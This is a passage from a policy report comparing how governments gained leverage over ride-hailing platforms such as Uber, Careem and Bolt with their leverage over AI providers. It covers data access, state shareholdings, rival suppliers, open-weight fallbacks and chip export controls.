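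Local businesses that use foreign AI models can also hold user data. When a bank builds a customer service chatbot on a foreign model, the model's provider receives the text of customers' questions and usually keeps it for a limited time, often 30 days. The bank may keep its own copy for years.

A ride-hailing company needs its trip records to charge passengers and settle complaints. An AI provider has less need to keep old conversations and can delete them. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. A government that wants to read conversations months later therefore depends on a rule requiring companies to keep them. In 2025 a New York judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, including those of people in other countries, such as Egypt. The order applied for several months.

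Egypt's cybercrime law, also from 2018, requires service providers to keep system logs for 180 days, including data that identify the user, according to Andersen's *Law No. 175 of 2018 Concerning Information Technology Crimes* (2025). The wording is general enough that officials could try to apply it to a chatbot without waiting for a law on AI. Enforcing it against a company with no office in Egypt would be harder.

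### How a government can get AI conversations

A government can ask the provider directly for user data. The American providers say they answer only valid legal requests, and American law restricts them from giving the content of private communications directly to a foreign authority. Police in Cairo or Nairobi usually have to make the request under a treaty, and an American court reviews it. Egypt could have used this process to seek Uber's records.

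Such requests have been few. OpenAI reported receiving 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosing information from 132 accounts. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the end of that year, so this was one account in more than two million. These figures will have grown with the service. They also exclude cases in which police unlocked a suspect's phone and read the conversations there without involving OpenAI.

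The World Bank's chapter *AI’s Political Impact* says that governments increasingly ask technology companies for personal data, and that such access becomes normal as requests grow. The safeguards depend on companies resisting excessive requests and governments making reasonable ones. Either practice can change with a new company policy or a new government.

Egypt had leverage over Uber that it lacks over most AI providers. Uber wanted a licence and had a large market in the country, while an AI provider that only sells subscriptions there needs no licence and may earn little. The government can block a provider, but blocking it doesn't produce user records. When Egypt blocked the encrypted messaging app Signal in December 2016, Signal's developer found a way around the block within a week. A provider is more likely to comply if it wants a public contract or a permit for a data centre. Careem's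 example suggests a regional AI company with half its customers in one country would also be easier to pressure than OpenAI or Google.

A government can obtain users' conversations more easily when a local organisation runs the AI service and stores them, because local courts and police can demand them from that organisation. A health ministry that runs an AI advice line may already hold its patients' conversations, and the AI provider may never learn that another ministry has asked to see them.

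Patients then depend on their country's data protection law. The World Bank finds that 73 per cent of developing countries had such a law in 2026, compared with 98 per cent of advanced economies. It also finds that authorities in developing countries rarely enforce these laws. Even a well-enforced law may not restrain the state. India's 2023 act, for example, lets the central government exempt its own agencies.

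### Does data localisation give a government leverage?

AI companies have begun to offer local storage without being forced to. In November 2025 OpenAI let business customers store their data in any of ten countries or regions, including India and the United Arab Emirates. The offer covered only stored data, so the model could still process a question in another country, and it excluded people using the free app. Microsoft announced the same month that it would go further with its Copilot assistant by processing customers' requests inside fifteen countries. Malaysia, South Africa and the Emirates were due to follow in 2026.

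Storing data locally mainly makes it easier for the government to access. Officials can serve an order on whoever runs the data centre, without involving the parent company or a foreign court, but they may get nothing readable if the provider encrypts the data and holds the keys abroad. Local storage does not keep other governments out. The World Bank notes that a cloud company's home country may still be able to obtain the data under its own law, for instance in a serious criminal investigation. RUSI, a British defence research institute, raises a similar worry about ride-hailing apps, since China's government has wide powers over data that Chinese companies collect. Data that a foreign company stores in Cairo may therefore be open to both Egypt's government and the government of the company's home country.

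Data localisation gives a government much less to bargain with, because a company that keeps another copy abroad loses almost nothing if it abandons the local one or officials seize it. The records also take little space. If a platform has a million rides a day in a country and keeps 10 kilobytes on each, enough for the route, price and names, its records for 180 days come to 1.8 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. AI conversations take more space, but storing text costs little compared with running the model.

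Egypt gained a right to Uber's data without having any servers in the country. Uber agreed to hand over records wherever it kept them because it needed a licence and wanted to stay in a large market. A government with such leverage can obtain data on request without requiring companies to store it locally, and a local storage requirement won't create that leverage where it is missing.

Requiring companies to process data locally, by contrast, brings expensive chips into the country, which gives the government the same temporary leverage as any data centre. Requiring a local office can have a similar effect. Either rule may also keep a provider out of a small country. A ministry that only wants to be able to change supplier needs neither rule, because its contract can entitle it to a usable copy of its records wherever the provider's servers are.

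## Governments as shareholders

Egypt's military intelligence wanted 5 per cent of Careem's local subsidiary and offered help with the authorities in return. In June 2016 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund paid 3.5 billion dollars for shares in Uber itself and took a seat on the board. A state that buys shares can hope for a profit and for a company that listens to its requests at home. But it also gains from the company's success, so it may regulate the company less strictly.

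### How the Saudi fund came to own part of Uber

Saudi Arabia had good reasons to want ride-hailing. It barred women from driving until 2018, and Riyadh had only a handful of public buses. Women made up about 80 per cent of Uber's and Careem's passengers in the kingdom, according to Fortune's *Uber Is Now Banned From Airport Pickups in This Middle Eastern Country* (2017). But the apps' legal status was unclear. Airport rules, for example, had long banned private drivers from offering rides to arriving passengers.

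Daraj Media, which examined the Uber Files for ICIJ, reported that Uber began courting the royal family and people close to it after meeting regulatory obstacles in the kingdom. Uber described two government ministers as "close allies" in internal documents and sent Plouffe to lobby there.

Bloomberg's *The Inside Story of How Uber Got Into Business* describes what followed, relying on more than half a dozen unnamed employees and investors. In spring 2016 Plouffe met Yasir Al-Rumayyan, who ran the Public Investment Fund (PIF), and learned more about the government's plan to depend less on oil. Uber and Didi were both spending heavily on discounts in China, and in May Apple invested a billion dollars in Didi. Uber's managers expected the two companies to call a truce eventually, and thought the one with more cash could hold out for better terms. The PIF paid the same price per share as an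 earlier investor, valuing Uber at 62.5 billion dollars. Its main request was a board seat, which went to Al-Rumayyan.

Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Uber Raises $3.5 Billion From Saudi Arabia*, reported the same sum, valuation and board seat on the day of the announcement. The money bought between 5 and 6 per cent of the company. Shortly before the investment, Uber had added Princess Reema bint Bandar, a member of the royal family known for supporting women's rights, to its policy advisory board. ICIJ's summary wrongly dates both her appointment and the investment to 2020.

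### Did the stake change Uber's treatment?

Elsewhere, Uber chose investors for their political connections. ICIJ describes how executives sought "strategic investors" with enough money in the company to help it past regulators in their own countries. MacGann wrote that Uber did not need the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's money as such, but that he could be a useful ally. Uber may have seen the Saudi fund the same way. But Uber badly needed the fund's money, which is enough to explain the deal, and nothing published from the leak shows the fund promising easier regulation in return.

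The Saudi investment probably did not win Uber favourable treatment, although the company went from a grey area to legal status within a year of it. The transport ministry had started work on licences shortly before mid-June 2016, and Careem, Uber's main rival, was among the first companies to receive one, two weeks after the Saudi money reached Uber, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Transport Ministry adopts smart apps to regulate vehicles* (2016). Uber's certificate was not reported until May 2017, in Enterprise's *Saudi has a framework to regulate ride-sharing apps* (2017). However, Careem also had state money, from a venture fund of the state-controlled Saudi Telecom, which itself invested another 100 million dollars in December 2016.

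New restrictions also followed the investment. In November 2016 the authorities told both companies to hire only Saudi nationals as new drivers. In March 2017 the traffic police said they would punish app drivers who picked up passengers at airports. That September the transport regulator required the apps to have their fares approved and to consult it before advertising, as TradeArabia's *Saudi Arabia suspends issue of new taxi licences* (2017) reported.

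The investment may have protected Uber from an outright ban, though this is harder to see in the record. The government had little reason to ban the apps anyway, because the country had few buses and barred half its adults from driving.

### What Saudi Arabia got for its money

The stake did poorly as an investment. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio* that the fund held 72.8 million Uber shares worth 4.99 billion dollars at the end of September 2026. If those are the shares it bought in 2016, they gained 43 per cent in a little over ten years, or about 3.5 per cent a year. The S&P 500 index of large American companies more than tripled over roughly the same period.

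The board seat gave the kingdom a say in disputes over Uber's leadership. When a group of investors forced Kalanick out in 2017, Al-Rumayyan did not join them. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Khosrowshahi withdrew from a Saudi investment conference but did not remove Al-Rumayyan from Uber's board. By then the Saudi government owned more than 10 per cent of Uber, by Bloomberg's count, because it had also supplied 45 billion of the 93 billion dollars in a fund run by the Japanese company SoftBank, another large Uber investor. Executives who had worked on the 2016 deal told Bloomberg that Khosrowshahi could do little to free the company from these ties. None of this shows that the seat affected how Uber treated drivers or passengers in Riyadh.

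The government did get jobs for citizens. Uber had 65,000 drivers in Saudi Arabia by May 2017, and 250,000 Saudis were driving for the apps in December 2020, 4,000 of them women, according to Argaam's *Saudi transport official says 16 companies licensed to operate in ride-hailing activity* (2021). The official said the apps had brought in over 6 billion riyals in three years, which is about 8,000 riyals (2,100 dollars) per driver per year. Even with half as many drivers on average, it would be about 4,300 dollars each, so driving must have been a side job for most of them. The jobs came from a rule that applied to Careem as well as Uber, and a government with no shares could have imposed the same rule.

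There is little evidence that Uber helped write the rules. Careem's Saudi chief executive said his team had worked closely with the ministry to understand what the licence required, which is a smaller role than drafting the requirements. By 2022 the companies were lobbying against the rules.

### Does a shareholder regulate less?

Critics of state shareholdings object that a government will not want to hurt a company it partly owns. The effect should depend on the size of the stake. If a rule on drivers' pay costs a platform 100 a year, a state that owns 5 per cent of it loses 5 as a shareholder. A state that owns half loses 50, and its finance ministry might well object to the rule. A tax of 100 would still leave that state 50 better off, because it would collect the full amount and lose only half of it as a shareholder.

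By this reasoning, a small stake in a global company should hardly restrain a regulator, and in Saudi Arabia it did not. In 2021 the authorities required drivers to own their cars personally, although families often share cars. Bloomberg's *Can't Catch an Uber in Riyadh?*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that in 2022 they began to enforce a five-year age limit on the cars. The tax authority meanwhile pursued companies in the sector for tens of millions of dollars in back taxes. One of the smaller platforms lost 70 per cent of its drivers, and its passengers' waiting times more than doubled.

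The platforms also had to pay about half a riyal (13 cents) per trip to Elm, a company that stores their trip data and passes driver, vehicle and trip information to the regulator. At the 100 million trips a year that the official figures imply, the fee would bring in about 13 million dollars. The wealth fund owns most of Elm. If it also owned 5 per cent of Uber, each dollar of Uber's profit that went to Elm cost the fund 5 cents through its Uber shares and earned it more than 50 cents through its Elm shares. The fund's conflict of interest therefore favoured at least this piece of regulation.

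Saudi regulators obtained a continuous feed of trip information, a requirement Egypt had dropped from its bill after objections. The Saudi state's shareholding does not explain the difference, because the regulator could have required the feed even if the state had owned no shares.

Another explanation for the strict rules is that the fund and the regulators did not coordinate. Karen Young of the Middle East Institute, an American research organisation, told Bloomberg that the government's drive for economic change encourages ministries to find new revenue, sometimes without consulting one another. If so, a company that sells shares to a state's wealth fund cannot count on the state's transport ministry for support.

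### Gulf money in AI companies

Gulf funds have since invested in three of the leading AI providers. The Saudi fund's largest reported holding is in SpaceX, whose AI division develops Grok. According to Ehsan, the fund owned 154 million SpaceX shares at the end of September 2026, worth 23.25 billion dollars, or 1.1 per cent of the company. It had paid less than a sixth of that sum for over 5 per cent of Uber and a board seat. How the fund acquired all its SpaceX shares is unclear, but Humain, an AI company it owns, announced in February 2026 that it had invested 3 billion dollars in xAI shortly before SpaceX took over xAI.

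Qatar's sovereign fund took part in three of Anthropic's funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, as Zawya reports. Abu Dhabi's MGX, a state-backed technology investor, joined the last of them, according to an announcement by Singapore's sovereign fund, GIC (2026). That round raised 65 billion dollars at a valuation of 965 billion, including 15 billion that other investors had already promised. More than twenty investors put in the remaining 50 billion, which bought about 5 per cent of the company. Each Gulf fund therefore probably bought well under 1 per cent of the company in that round.

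Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its rules leave outside investors little power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. A separate trust elects the other four. Even if the Gulf funds hold ordinary voting shares, they cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes.

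OpenAI's investors also cannot choose its directors. MGX invested in the company in October 2024, but under the structure OpenAI adopted a year later, its non-profit foundation appoints the board.

| Provider | Gulf state investors | Size of stake | Effect of their votes | Data centre in the investor's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Grok) | Saudi Arabia's PIF | 1.1 per cent | Too few to decide anything | Planned with Humain, 500 megawatts |
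| Anthropic | Qatar's fund, Abu Dhabi's MGX | Not announced, probably small | Founders and trust choose the board | None known |
| OpenAI | Abu Dhabi's MGX | Not announced | Foundation appoints the board | Abu Dhabi site, one gigawatt planned |

The data centres matter more to these states than the votes. OpenAI and its partners announced the Abu Dhabi site seven months after MGX's investment. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42, the local company building the site. He could therefore weigh both deals together, which is better evidence of a link than the dates alone. But it does not show that OpenAI came because of the money, since Abu Dhabi also had cheap power, land and, eventually, American permission to import the chips.

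Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. They and other suppliers have leverage through contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence of a supplier using these terms to put pressure on the company. A government that hosts a data centre could likewise write its demands into the lease or power contract without owning shares.

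### Why most governments cannot do the same

Most countries could not afford a comparable stake in a leading AI company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, a stake the size of the one Saudi Arabia bought in Uber would have cost more than 50 billion dollars, over three times Rwanda's annual output. A government that had to borrow the money would profit only if the shares earned more than the interest on its debt, and Saudi Arabia's return on Uber would not have covered that interest.

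A government could buy a small stake in Anthropic, since its ordinary shares now trade on the stock exchange. But it would be buying from another investor, so the company would receive no money and have no reason to offer anything in return. Saudi Arabia had influence in 2016 because Uber was losing patience with its fight for the Chinese market and needed a very large sum at once. AI companies need even more. Anthropic has about 900 billion dollars in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, which is about as much as the Saudi fund's total assets. It netted an estimated 117 billion dollars from its listing and an accompanying private sale. An investment of 100 million dollars would not matter to a company of that size.

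Nor would shares protect a country if the provider's home government stopped the sale, since an export control overrides whatever the shareholders want.

### Buying together and owning the building

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that states that cannot build frontier models negotiate guarantees of access and share AI capability within their region, among other measures. Neighbouring governments could start by buying access together. Latin American countries have bought vaccines through a joint fund at the Pan American Health Organization since the late 1970s, and suppliers must offer the fund their lowest price.

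Suppose ten health ministries each pay an AI provider 5 million dollars a year, and thoroughly testing a rival's model costs 2 million. For a single ministry, the test would cost the equivalent of 40 per cent of its annual bill, so it would probably skip it. If all ten split the cost, each would pay 200,000 dollars. They would then have a better alternative if negotiations failed and could credibly threaten to switch, even though their combined 50 million dollars a year would still be a small contract for a frontier provider.

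A joint purchase is harder to organise for AI than for vaccines. Every country can use the same vaccine, but an advice line has to work in local languages and comply with each country's data law. The provider can also offer one member a better deal, or a donor can offer it a free service, which leaves the rest with less bargaining power. The members would have to commit not to buy separately for the length of the contract.

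A government can also acquire a share in a local data centre by contributing land and a grid connection. In the earlier invented example, the building and power supply cost 400 and the chips 600. A state that contributed land and a connection worth 100 could own a quarter of the company that holds the building. It would not own the chips, which are short-lived, but it would receive a share of the rent from whoever installed them. As a shareholder, it could also see accounts that officials normally cannot.

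But the state would share the loss if the tenant left and the building stood empty, and that risk would strengthen the tenant's bargaining position. The state could limit its loss by insisting on the right to let the building to another company as soon as the tenant leaves.

The objection about lenient regulation is also stronger here than for Uber. With a quarter of the shares, the government would bear a quarter of the cost of any rule that limited the site's use of water or electricity. The Saudi transport regulator was tough on a company that another part of the state partly owned. A government with a share in a data centre could try to separate the two roles in the same way, by giving the inspections to an office that neither holds the shares nor receives the rent.

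## Rival suppliers

Few governments can buy influence over a foreign company, but a competitor gives a government a better fallback, which limits what the company can demand. The competitor must already be operating, because passengers can't wait while a newcomer recruits drivers. It also needs a different owner and must be able to survive whatever drove the first company out.

A rival also helps officials judge a company's complaints, because a company can't easily argue that a rule is unworkable when a competitor has complied with it. South Africa gave ride-hailing platforms until 11 March 2026 to register with its national transport regulator. Bolt applied in November 2025 and received its certificate by the end of February. Uber missed the deadline and, by September, had not confirmed that it held a certificate, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site.

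### Why starting a ride-hailing app is cheap

Aralu points out that a new platform needs reliable software, a payment system, marketing and enough users, but no cars or employed drivers. It can use existing drivers, who work on several apps at once. Techpoint Africa, a Nigerian technology site, reports that most of Uber's drivers in Nigeria were already working for Bolt and inDrive. This weakens the usual advantage of a large platform, which is that passengers and drivers attract each other.

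Newcomers also compete by charging drivers differently. In Kenya, the local app Rapid Ride charges drivers a subscription instead of a commission. Tada, a firm from Singapore that charges drivers a flat fee, would have to compete with Rapid Ride for the same drivers, according to a note from the Singaporean university NTU (2026).

Surviving in a ride-hailing market is much harder than entering it. By one estimate that Aralu cites, more than 2,500 ride-hailing apps tried to enter Nigeria while Uber was there. In The Guardian Nigeria's *Uber exit sparks mixed reactions in Nigeria’s $450m e-hailing market* (2026), the Lagos chairman of the app drivers' union named 26 of Uber's challengers, few of which passengers would recognize today. If a platform leaves, a government can therefore count on the two or three apps that already have passengers to replace it, but not on a new entrant.

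### Uber in Nigeria

Uber opened in Lagos in July 2014, a year after its competitor Easy Taxi. Bolt followed in 2016, inDrive in 2019 and LagRide, which the Lagos state government backs, in 2022. LagRide is unusual in working with a car company that supplies its vehicles, and it added 400 new ones in 2026. The state therefore has a fallback that no foreign head office can shut down, but it also regulates LagRide's competitors.

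Competition pushed down fares and standards. In Condia's *How Uber rewired Nigeria’s transport before leaving a heavy debt*, Collins, a driver who worked with Uber for nine years, said that Uber at first refused cars made before 2010 but later accepted some from 1999. He said companies cut fares of 10,000 naira to 3,000 or 4,000, and that drivers bore the loss. Drivers' ability to switch apps depends on who owns the car. Both drivers Condia interviewed said that those who leased cars from Moove, a company that worked with Uber, had the least freedom.

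On 30 July 2026, Nigeria's federal airports authority told its airport managers to bar Uber and Bolt until they had agreed licences. Passengers complained about more expensive rides, and on 27 August the aviation minister told the authority to deal with the complaints. Premium Times' *Uber Exits Nigeria After 12 Years of Operation* (2026) reports that the authority then cleared Bolt to return. Uber closed in Nigeria and Uganda on 2 September, but denied that the closures were connected to the airports.

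Uber closed in Ivory Coast on 24 September 2025, after almost six years in Abidjan. Two rivals with government authorisation remained there, according to Tech In Africa's *Uber Exits Abidjan After Six Years*.

Most Nigerian drivers and passengers switched to other platforms. "The market is still here in Nigeria," one driver in Abuja, who was already registered on several platforms, told Peoples Gazette (*Nigerians 'won't be missing' Uber as drivers, passengers share ride-hailing experiences*, 2026). A trader who had used Uber's courier service to deliver her goods had to find another. Some drivers were worse off, because a platform with fewer competitors has less reason to treat them well. In October a driver at Lagos airport, who was working nearly 14 hours a day, said business had been bad and had worsened since Uber left, according to allAfrica's *Uber's Exit From Nigeria Highlights Platform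 Workers' Exposure to AI Risks* (2026). Collins said Bolt had raised its fares and commissions once it no longer needed drivers' goodwill.

### Why Uber left

Uber said only that it had reviewed its priorities and investments in Africa. Akanbi (2026) notes in *When Global Giants Find Nigeria Too Costly to Stay* that the company did not blame the economy, government policy or competition.

The weak naira, the most obvious explanation for Uber's exit, made Nigeria less attractive to every platform, as did rising costs. Neither explains why Uber left while Bolt and inDrive stayed, or why it left after the naira had been strengthening for a year. The naira fell from about 460 to the dollar in 2023 to nearly 1,800, then recovered to about 1,324. A 25 per cent commission on a 10,000 naira fare was worth 5.43 dollars at the first rate and 1.89 at the last. Fares rose, but drivers complained that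 they did not keep up with costs, since petrol prices had risen by more than 580 per cent under the current president.

Competition explains that better, though Uber's problem may have been the distance drivers travelled to collect passengers rather than the worse terms most accounts suggest. A driver in Abuja told Peoples Gazette that he sometimes had to drive seven to ten kilometres to collect an Uber passenger, whereas Bolt's were usually nearby. The evidence on terms is mixed. Onukwue (2026), in *Uber's Nigeria exit furthers retreat from Africa*, judges from conversations with drivers that Bolt offered them better terms. But the Abuja driver said Uber took 25 per cent and Bolt 35, while a driver who spoke to The Guardian Nigeria put Uber's total deductions at 16 per cent and its rivals' at 14 or less.

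On a 10-kilometre trip with a fare of 10,000 naira, a driver would earn 7,500 naira from Uber at a 25% commission and 6,500 from Bolt at 35%. But if the Uber passenger is 7 kilometres away and the Bolt passenger is 2, the driver covers 17 kilometres for Uber and 12 for Bolt. Bolt then pays more per kilometre, 542 naira against 441, despite its higher commission. A platform that falls behind in passengers can stay behind, because drivers answer its requests less often and waiting times grow.

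Regulation probably mattered less. The airport ban covered Bolt too, and Bolt was soon back. Lagos and Abuja ban motorcycle taxis in most areas, which keeps Uber out of a business it runs in Kenya, but the bans also apply to its rivals. TechCabal's opinion piece *The real lesson of Uber’s departure from Nigeria* (2026) blames infrastructure more than competition, but Bolt uses the same roads.

Several writers link Uber's exit from Nigeria to self-driving cars. Uber has committed more than $10 billion to them, and Nigerian roads will not suit them for years. On the day it left Nigeria, Uber also announced 3,300 job cuts, about a tenth of its workforce, and said it would reinvest the savings. This is consistent with a company losing interest in small markets. By an unconfirmed estimate, Nigerians spent about $450 million on ride-hailing in 2025, while customers worldwide spent $58 billion on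 Uber's services in a single quarter of 2026. But Uber also entered Morocco and Mauritius during the same twelve months, and neither is an obvious place for robotaxis.

Charlie Robertson, an economist quoted by Onukwue, observes that the African countries where Uber remains produce more than 2,000 dollars per person a year. Uber left Ivory Coast, which also exceeds that figure.

The most likely explanation is a weak competitive position in a market whose dollar value had collapsed, and the restructuring probably determined the timing. Uber publishes no results for individual African countries, so outsiders cannot check this.

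The journalist David Hundeyin has a more hostile theory, that Uber used investors' money to undercut rivals so that it could raise prices once they were gone. Aralu replies that this strategy works only if rivals cannot come back, and in Nigeria they kept arriving. The reply is convincing for Nigeria but weaker as a general rule, because Uber seems to have raised fares and commissions in Mexico City after it won most of the market.

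### Four African markets or six

Reports of the exit differ on how many African countries Uber still serves. Africanews' *Drivers 'shocked' as Uber exits Nigeria, Uganda with competition, costs rising* lists four (Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa), as does Condia. TechCentral lists six, adding Morocco and Mauritius.

The correct count is six, or five without services run with a partner. Uber's *Marhaba Morocco* (2025) announced that the app would launch in Marrakesh and Casablanca on 27 November 2025, and a year later Le360's *Un an après son retour au Maroc, Uber roule toujours* reported that it was operating in five cities. In Mauritius, passengers have been able to book taxis since 25 March 2026 through a local company's platform that uses Uber's technology, according to IBL Group's *Taxi by ala-lila, powered by Uber*.

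In both new markets Uber works only with licensed vehicles. That is a long way from how it entered Lagos or Delhi.

### Uber's purchase of Careem

In March 2019 Uber agreed to buy Careem, its main competitor in the Middle East, for $3.1 billion. The purchase closed in January 2020. It mattered most in Egypt, where the two companies had nearly the whole market. When Uber's app stopped working properly in Cairo in January 2019, passengers had switched to Careem, but after the purchase both apps had the same owner.

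Egypt's competition authority had no general power to approve mergers in advance, so it treated the planned deal as an agreement between competitors, which the law let it restrict. In 2018 it warned the companies that they would need its permission. In December 2019 it approved the purchase on conditions. Uber had to drop exclusivity terms, give competitors access to certain trip and map data, and accept limits on fare increases and surge pricing. The conditions were to last up to five years, under independent monitoring.

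The price limits were a substitute for the competition that the purchase had removed, and somebody had to enforce them. The conditions on data and exclusivity were meant to restore competition by making entry easier. They suit a government with few inspectors better, because a new competitor that can't get the data will complain. Didi opened in Egypt in 2021, and inDrive also expanded there. But newcomers entered Nigeria without any such help, so the conditions may not be why these companies entered Egypt.

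Uber has continued to absorb Careem. When Uber returned to Morocco, it moved Careem's users and drivers there to its own app, the news site Yabiladi reports. In June 2026 it paid $100 million for another 12.5 per cent of Careem's delivery and payments business, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Boosts Stake in Commerce App Careem for $100 Million* (2026). That left the Emirati group e&, previously the majority owner, with 37.5 per cent.

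### How easily one AI model replaces another

Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts about four substantial companies selling access to closed models, whose parameters the developer does not release. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to another in minutes. A software firm can quickly connect its product to a different model because the interfaces are similar. It can also split its questions between providers, much as a driver keeps two ride-hailing apps open.

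Testing whether the second model does the job takes longer. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and a model that does well in English may do poorly in Yoruba or Quechua. A health ministry has to check hundreds of answers before letting patients rely on them.

Entry is also much more expensive in AI than in ride-hailing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that training a single frontier model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But just as a new ride-hailing app can use existing drivers, a new AI company or a government can start with an open-weight model that somebody else has paid to train.

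### Open-weight models as a fallback

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, among them Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models). American companies also publish open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Once a ministry has downloaded a model, the developer cannot take it back.

How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap at four months on its combined index in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers can train for tests they have seen. In December 2026 the best open models were still some months behind.

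A lag of a few months matters little for a service that answers questions about vaccination dates. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automated tasks, which make up much of the work of public offices. The lag matters more in defending computer networks. When British and American government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, it took full control of its target in none of 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in about 20, although the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards.

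Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far more than one chip's memory can hold. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large data centres imply 30,000 to 50,000 dollars of capital and roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At 40,000 dollars each, 64 chips cost about 2.6 million dollars.

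The table applies those figures to a hypothetical advice line that answers 10,000 questions a day. At 2,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) per exchange, the line would use 7.3 billion tokens a year. The token prices, a four-year chip life and electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour are also assumptions.

| How the ministry runs the model | Cost a year before staff (dollars) | Who can cut it off |
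|---|---|---|
| Closed model, 5 dollars per million tokens | 36,500 | The provider or its home government |
| Open model on a hosting company's computers, 1 dollar per million tokens | 7,300 | The host, but another host can run the same model |
| Small open model on 8 chips of its own | About 91,000 | No foreign company |
| Kimi K3 on 64 chips of its own | About 724,000 | No foreign company |

Six engineers, enough for a thin round-the-clock rota, would add 240,000 dollars a year at 40,000 each, over twice the cost of the small system itself. The small system may still be good enough. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI-based public services ran on an organisation's own modest hardware.

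Owning the chips is expensive insurance for a single advice line. Chips cost the same whether they are busy or idle, so the cost per query falls as use rises. *Thomson* (2026), a report from an organisation that runs models for its own staff and products, found that hosting GLM-5.2 itself cost 19.7 per cent less than paying outside companies to run it. Its system had processed 370 billion tokens within months, about fifty times what the advice line uses in a year. A government would need to run many services on the same machines to approach that level of use. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system of this kind would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

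The cheapest arrangement is to rent an open model from a hosting company and keep a copy of its parameters. Several hosts can offer the same model, so the ministry can change host without testing everything again. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that cheap hosted access makes a country dependent on foreign platforms and sends its data through them. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a government can lose a hosted service as suddenly as a closed one, and advise it to be able to run its stored copy itself.

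### American limits on Chinese chips

Since most of the best open models are Chinese, anything that slows Chinese developers also weakens this fallback. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got round this by renting chips in other countries, but a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for many of these rentals. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to rented chips abroad entirely.

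Suppose a new open model is four months behind the closed frontier when it comes out. The gap grows to ten months before the next release if open models come out every six months, and to sixteen if they come out once a year. Slower releases would hurt a government that wants to keep up with the frontier, but models already on its own machines would keep working as before.

Chip controls can also restrict the government itself, because the chips that run these models are mostly American designs. In January 2025 the United States issued a framework that would have capped the computing power most countries could import. It withdrew the framework that May, before the main obligations took effect, and the caps would not have covered small orders, such as one for sixty-four chips.

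Political decisions are a bigger risk than shortages. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes support for open-source communities, especially in the Global South, as part of China's external AI strategy. Beijing therefore has a reason to let its companies publish their models for now, but it could change its mind. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Such limits could stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models for customers abroad. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open models, but the leading developers of closed models did not sign it at first.

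### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp in Brazil

A competing chatbot is of little use as a fallback if people can't reach it. Brazilians use WhatsApp, which Meta owns, to deal with shops, banks and public offices, and several AI companies offered their chatbots there. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would ban general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service starting 15 January 2026, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. Meta said the chatbots strained a system it had built for businesses to message their customers.

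Two start-ups, Luzia and Zapia, complained to Brazil's competition authority, CADE. On 12 January 2026 CADE opened an investigation and ordered Meta to suspend the terms in the meantime. Meta exempted Brazilian phone numbers but contested the order. In March it said it would let rivals serve Brazilian users for a fee per message.

The fee could do much of what the ban would have done. If it were one cent a message, for example, a user who receives 300 answers a month would cost the chatbot company $3, which is more than most users of free chatbots bring in. CADE would then have to judge whether the fee is fair, which is harder than judging whether a ban is.

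Still, CADE used ordinary competition law and stepped in before the terms took effect, whereas Colombia's taxi companies waited more than three and a half years for a ruling against Uber. Brazil has an experienced competition authority and a market that Meta does not want to lose. A smaller country with neither would probably have to hope that a decision in Brazil or Europe changed Meta's policy everywhere, but Meta limited its Brazilian exemption to Brazilian phone numbers.

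### Paying for a second supplier

The World Bank advises governments to build systems that can work with several AI providers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model. Two American suppliers would protect a ministry against one company's price rise but not against a US government order such as the one that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

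Whether it is worth paying to keep a second model ready depends on the service. Suppose an advice line is worth 100,000 dollars a month to the public, and the supplier withdraws the model it runs on. A ministry with no alternative ready needs four months to replace the model, and the public loses 400,000 dollars' worth of service. A ministry that has already tested a second model needs a week, and the loss is about 25,000. If keeping the second model ready costs 50,000 a year, it pays for itself as insurance when the chance of a withdrawal is above 13 per cent a year, which is a high threshold. If being able to leave also gets the ministry a 5 per cent discount on an annual bill of 500,000, the net cost falls to 25,000 and the threshold to about 7 per cent.

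A district office with a bill of 5,000 dollars should not bother with a second contract. It could still keep a few hundred real questions with staff-approved answers, and its own copy of its records. These cost little, and the office would need them to test a replacement. For larger services, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular practice in moving critical work from the closed model to the open one. Otherwise, officials may discover only after the first supplier withdraws that the second supplier's model cannot read their forms.

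## The role of the company's home government

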